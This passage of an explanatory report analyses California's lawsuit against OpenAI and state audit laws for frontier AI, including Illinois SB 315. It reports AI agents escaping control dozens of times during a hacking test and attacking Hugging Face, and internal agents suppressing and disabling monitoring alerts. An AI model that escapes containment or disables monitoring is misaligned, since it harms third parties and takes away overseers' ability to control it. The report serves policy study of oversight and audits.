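The state and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has cooperated. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have given those briefings and still withheld records that investigators want.

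OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. There is some support for this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that testing groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But rivals' poor controls would not excuse OpenAI if it had told the public that its own controls were strong.

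Bonta had a political reason to be careful with OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Budget projections suggest that this money helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that his silence about GPT-5.3-Codex had more to do with that particular case than with fear of OpenAI.

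### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53.

The most likely reason is that Bonta wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 allows him to recover a civil penalty, but unlike the older laws, it doesn't provide for court orders that would make a company improve its monitoring. Bonta has asked for injunctions, for restitution, and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

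He also asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53, which is $1 million. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. The total could be far larger if it counted each misleading statement, or each person a statement reached.

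A claim about misleading statements is also easier to bring under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. SB 53's rule covers statements about catastrophic risk or a company's safety framework, and it has the good-faith exception. Under the older law, the state can challenge any business statement that is likely to deceive the public, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. An ordinary assurance that testing took place in a secure environment can be the basis for a claim.

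The nuisance claim has even less to do with disclosure. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing could harm organizations and people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI could in theory have disclosed every risk accurately and still have created a nuisance, so a critic who finds a mistake in a system card can add little to this claim.

SB 53 may still become relevant. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project alleged in February. If those policies include the Preparedness Framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53, which requires a company's framework to address the risk that models used internally will get around the company's oversight. A violation of SB 53 could also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

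It is less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most types of incident involve death, physical injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has claimed that the attack caused any of these. Another type covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes cases where the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI's test was about hacking, not evading OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just escaped unnoticed.

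The complaint's opening pages refer to third parties who had discovered other attacks, and quote a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. They do not mention a system card or the Midas Project. The suit and the Midas Project both accuse OpenAI of breaking internal rules, but that similarity is therefore weak evidence that the watchdog influenced the suit, especially since the attack gave Bonta an obvious reason to look at OpenAI's testing practices.

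### OpenAI's published claims as evidence

The suit resembles the work of outside readers in one respect, because the state compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI kept testing even when evidence suggested its safeguards were inadequate.

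Bonta's complaint also cites two less flattering OpenAI publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

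If an attorney general quotes a company's worst findings in court, its lawyers may want the next system card to contain fewer of them. SB 53 offers only limited protection against this, because it lets companies publish summaries. But the deception claim depends on reassuring statements that the state believes were untrue, so a company that publishes bad news promptly is less exposed to it than one that promises strict control and later admits it did not have it. The nuisance claim poses a greater risk to disclosure, because an honest account of a dangerous test could help prove that the test was dangerous.

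The Federal Trade Commission could make a similar comparison, since it enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. So far its interest appears broader. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a senior official described the agency's industry-wide inquiry as an effort to uncover dangers that AI labs' technology may pose to consumers. That description does not mention the accuracy of system cards or other published safety claims.

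No court has yet ruled on California's allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thought that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what had happened. Discovery might be more useful to readers of system cards than such an order, because it could show how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the test, which Casar had asked without success. But Myrow notes that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

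## From published reports to outside audits

OpenAI told California's attorney general, who was already investigating the company, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. An audit requirement would have an outsider check a developer's records every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. California lawmakers added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it by September. Illinois enacted one in July 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire auditors starting in 2028.

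### The case for checking

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called SB 53 a good first step because it holds companies to their own commitments, but objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep them. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the group feared that California would act only on fairly egregious violations.

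The group also complained that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. An audit wouldn't fix this, because an auditor checking that company against its own framework would have to report that it had complied.

The group quoted Governor Newsom's experts for support. They had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must validate the industry's claims. The group did not name a system card that an outside check had shown to be wrong. Such examples are hard to find, partly because outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a card.

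The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex three months later partly bears out the group's prediction. The Midas Project found the apparent violation without an audit, but it couldn't examine the tests and internal reviews that OpenAI cited in its defense. An auditor could have read both and reported whether they supported OpenAI's account.

### California's dropped clause

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made much the same argument four months before the advocacy group did, in their July 2025 analysis of SB 53. They wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty, and they called independent audits "essential" to the bill's main objective.

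They also argued that earlier audits of the energy industry could have changed the course of the climate crisis. That is a lot to expect of an audit. Auditors might have exposed the companies' internal forecasts sooner, but governments would still have had to act on them.

Wiener accepted the staff's amendment. Starting in 2030, it would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether the company had substantially complied with its safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The question about clarity would have been relevant to the Codex dispute, because OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous.

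The public would have learned very little from these audits. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary, which the bill exempted from California's public records law. The attorney general would then have published anonymized, aggregated information once a year, so a watchdog might have learned that a developer had broken its protocol, but not which one.

The audit also wouldn't have directly covered system cards. The auditor could have seen everything the company produced to comply with the law, including its transparency reports, but would only have had to assess compliance with the protocol.

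The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records that the amended bill went back to the committee on September 8. The clause had been removed by then, and the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the omission of audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Staff had written in July that the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" into how companies develop models, but changed this to "some insight and scrutiny" in September.

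It isn't clear which opponents asked for the cut. The trade groups' July letters responded to a draft that had no audit clause, so they offer little evidence. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes to the bill when it interviewed him at an event on November 10. The newspaper also overstated the effect of auditing when it wrote that audits "would have ensured" that companies followed their safety plans. An annual audit may not find a violation until months after it happens, and these audits were more than four years away.

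### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

The trade groups had complained in July about the bill's "substantial compliance costs". An auditor's fee is unlikely to trouble a company with more than $500 million in revenue that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The demand on its safety staff's time is a more serious burden, because researchers can't test models while they're answering an auditor's questions.

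Audits can partly address the objections about trade secrets and security, which were mostly objections to publishing information. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read material that would be dangerous to publish, though every extra person with access is another possible source of leaks.

The strongest objection, which commenters on the California experts' draft had raised, is the shortage of qualified auditors and agreed standards. Without such standards, two competent auditors can reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer can hire the one it expects to be more lenient.

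Committee staff replied that governments can help create a market that serves the public, and gave auditors until 2030 to prepare. This is reasonable, since few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. The shortage also matters less for audits that check whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, because those mainly require access to records. An auditor judging whether the tests show that the model is safe would also need the standards that the commenters said were missing.

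### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws generally rely on documents that developers write themselves, including system cards.

Much of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, requires the same four summaries in a transparency report, and lets a developer put them in a system card. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help a watchdog compare many cards at once, though the law doesn't prescribe a common format.

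The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The table compares the requirement with the clause California dropped.

| | California's dropped clause | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2028 |
| Who audits | An independent third party with expertise in compliance and model safety | An independent third party with access to experts in model safety and no financial interest in the developer |
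| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the company's safety protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough | Compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements |
| What the auditor sees | Everything the company produced to comply with the law, plus other necessary material | All necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents |
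| What the public sees | Anonymized information in an annual state report | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
| System cards | Not directly | The parts that fall under these rules |

The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation from the rules and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers will know which company the report describes, unlike under California's dropped version.

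Under the version of the Illinois bill that the Senate sent to the House, a developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Watchdogs therefore face the same obstacle as in California, but they can attach an auditor's findings to their complaints.

### How independent the auditor would be

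The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the law doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed.

Developers can also make auditors work on company premises and stop them from taking notes or copying documents. These restrictions resemble the supervised access that Representative Greg Casar criticized after the Hugging Face break-in. An Illinois auditor has a stronger position than the investigators in that case, because the law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that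 the tests were necessary to check compliance.

The law also leaves unclear how much the state will see. Developers must send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the auditor's report, the law again allows redactions. But another section exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some full copies. California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer, because it would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies.

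### What an audit could find in a system card

A developer might write in a system card that an outside group tested its new model for a month before release and found no serious problems. Today a reader can't check that claim unless the testers publish their own account. An Illinois auditor could ask for the contract, the dates of access and the group's full report. If the group had the model for only three days, or found a serious problem that the card leaves out, the auditor could report that the company had probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

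Auditors will have more trouble with judgments. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, complained that Anthropic was too confident about Claude Mythos 5.2. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had run the assessments its framework called for and had summarized the results fairly. But SB 315 doesn't require a developer's conclusion to be correct, and its ban on misleading statements, like California's, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic had followed its framework and sincerely held a defensible view, the auditor might have nothing to report.

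Much of a typical system card would fall outside the audit. The law covers catastrophic risks, defined almost exactly as in SB 53, so the auditor has no duty to check coding scores or what the developer writes about teenagers who use its chatbot. The EU's Code of Practice has a different gap. It calls for outside tests but not for outside judgment of the developer's case for releasing a model.

SB 315 would still considerably help outside readers, who have had no way to check the internal evidence behind a system card. An audit would give them a second account of that evidence, even if the company redacted parts.

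### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither it nor California's SB 53 requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Readers in New York will have no auditor's report to compare with a system card unless the developer publishes one voluntarily or to comply with Illinois law.

In July 2025, California committee staff called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, and cited the New York bill as a reason to add them. But their footnote links to an earlier version of that bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation linked to a later version that November, and its examples of bills with audits were from Illinois and Michigan rather than New York. New York had probably dropped its audit requirement before the California analysis came out,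 which would mean that California legislators were following a provision no longer in the bill.

The advocacy group valued the RAISE Act because the version that New York's legislature passed required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Those requirements address the problem of a company faithfully following a worthless framework, which an Illinois auditor can't solve.

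California lawmakers have also tried to regulate auditing separately. The 2025 version of AB 1405, by the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense in some injury lawsuits. Neither version would have required developers to submit their system cards to an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on independent verification.

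### Who supported the Illinois law

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effect on open-source developers, according to Particle News. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News.

The two companies had practical reasons to accept audits. They already employed people to write frameworks and system cards, so they could comply more easily than a newer rival. The California experts had suggested that outside verification could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits by showing that it had followed best practices. OpenAI had said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and a favorable audit would be better evidence than its own assurance. The companies' support may have been sincere, but a company that supports audits in principle can still resist an auditor who asks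 for embarrassing records.

The law contains no findings on why Illinois wanted audits and cites no system card or critic. According to AnIntent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, said AI companies "grade their own homework". California's committee staff had used nearly the same image a year earlier. The phrase is too common to prove borrowing, but it shows that advocates were making the same general argument in both states.

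Illinois legislators had been considering audits for some time. In November 2025, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation cited an amended version of an earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, as an example of a bill that included audits, so the paper can't have introduced the idea to the state. The Hugging Face break-in didn't prompt SB 315 either, because Pritzker signed the bill ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

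### The White House accord and federal law

When he signed the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework", but only the Illinois law requires audits.

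In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress could override the states more directly by passing a statute. If it chose a national standard modeled on SB 53, as Americans for Responsible Innovation feared, it could end the Illinois audits without replacing them.

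Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315 lets the state designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of the Illinois ones. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This keeps weak federal rules from replacing the audit requirement, but only if Congress leaves the choice to Illinois.

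On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a court could not punish a signatory under it for never hiring an auditor. The accord would probably not qualify as a substitute under the Illinois law, because section 17 calls for a federal document that "requires" audits.
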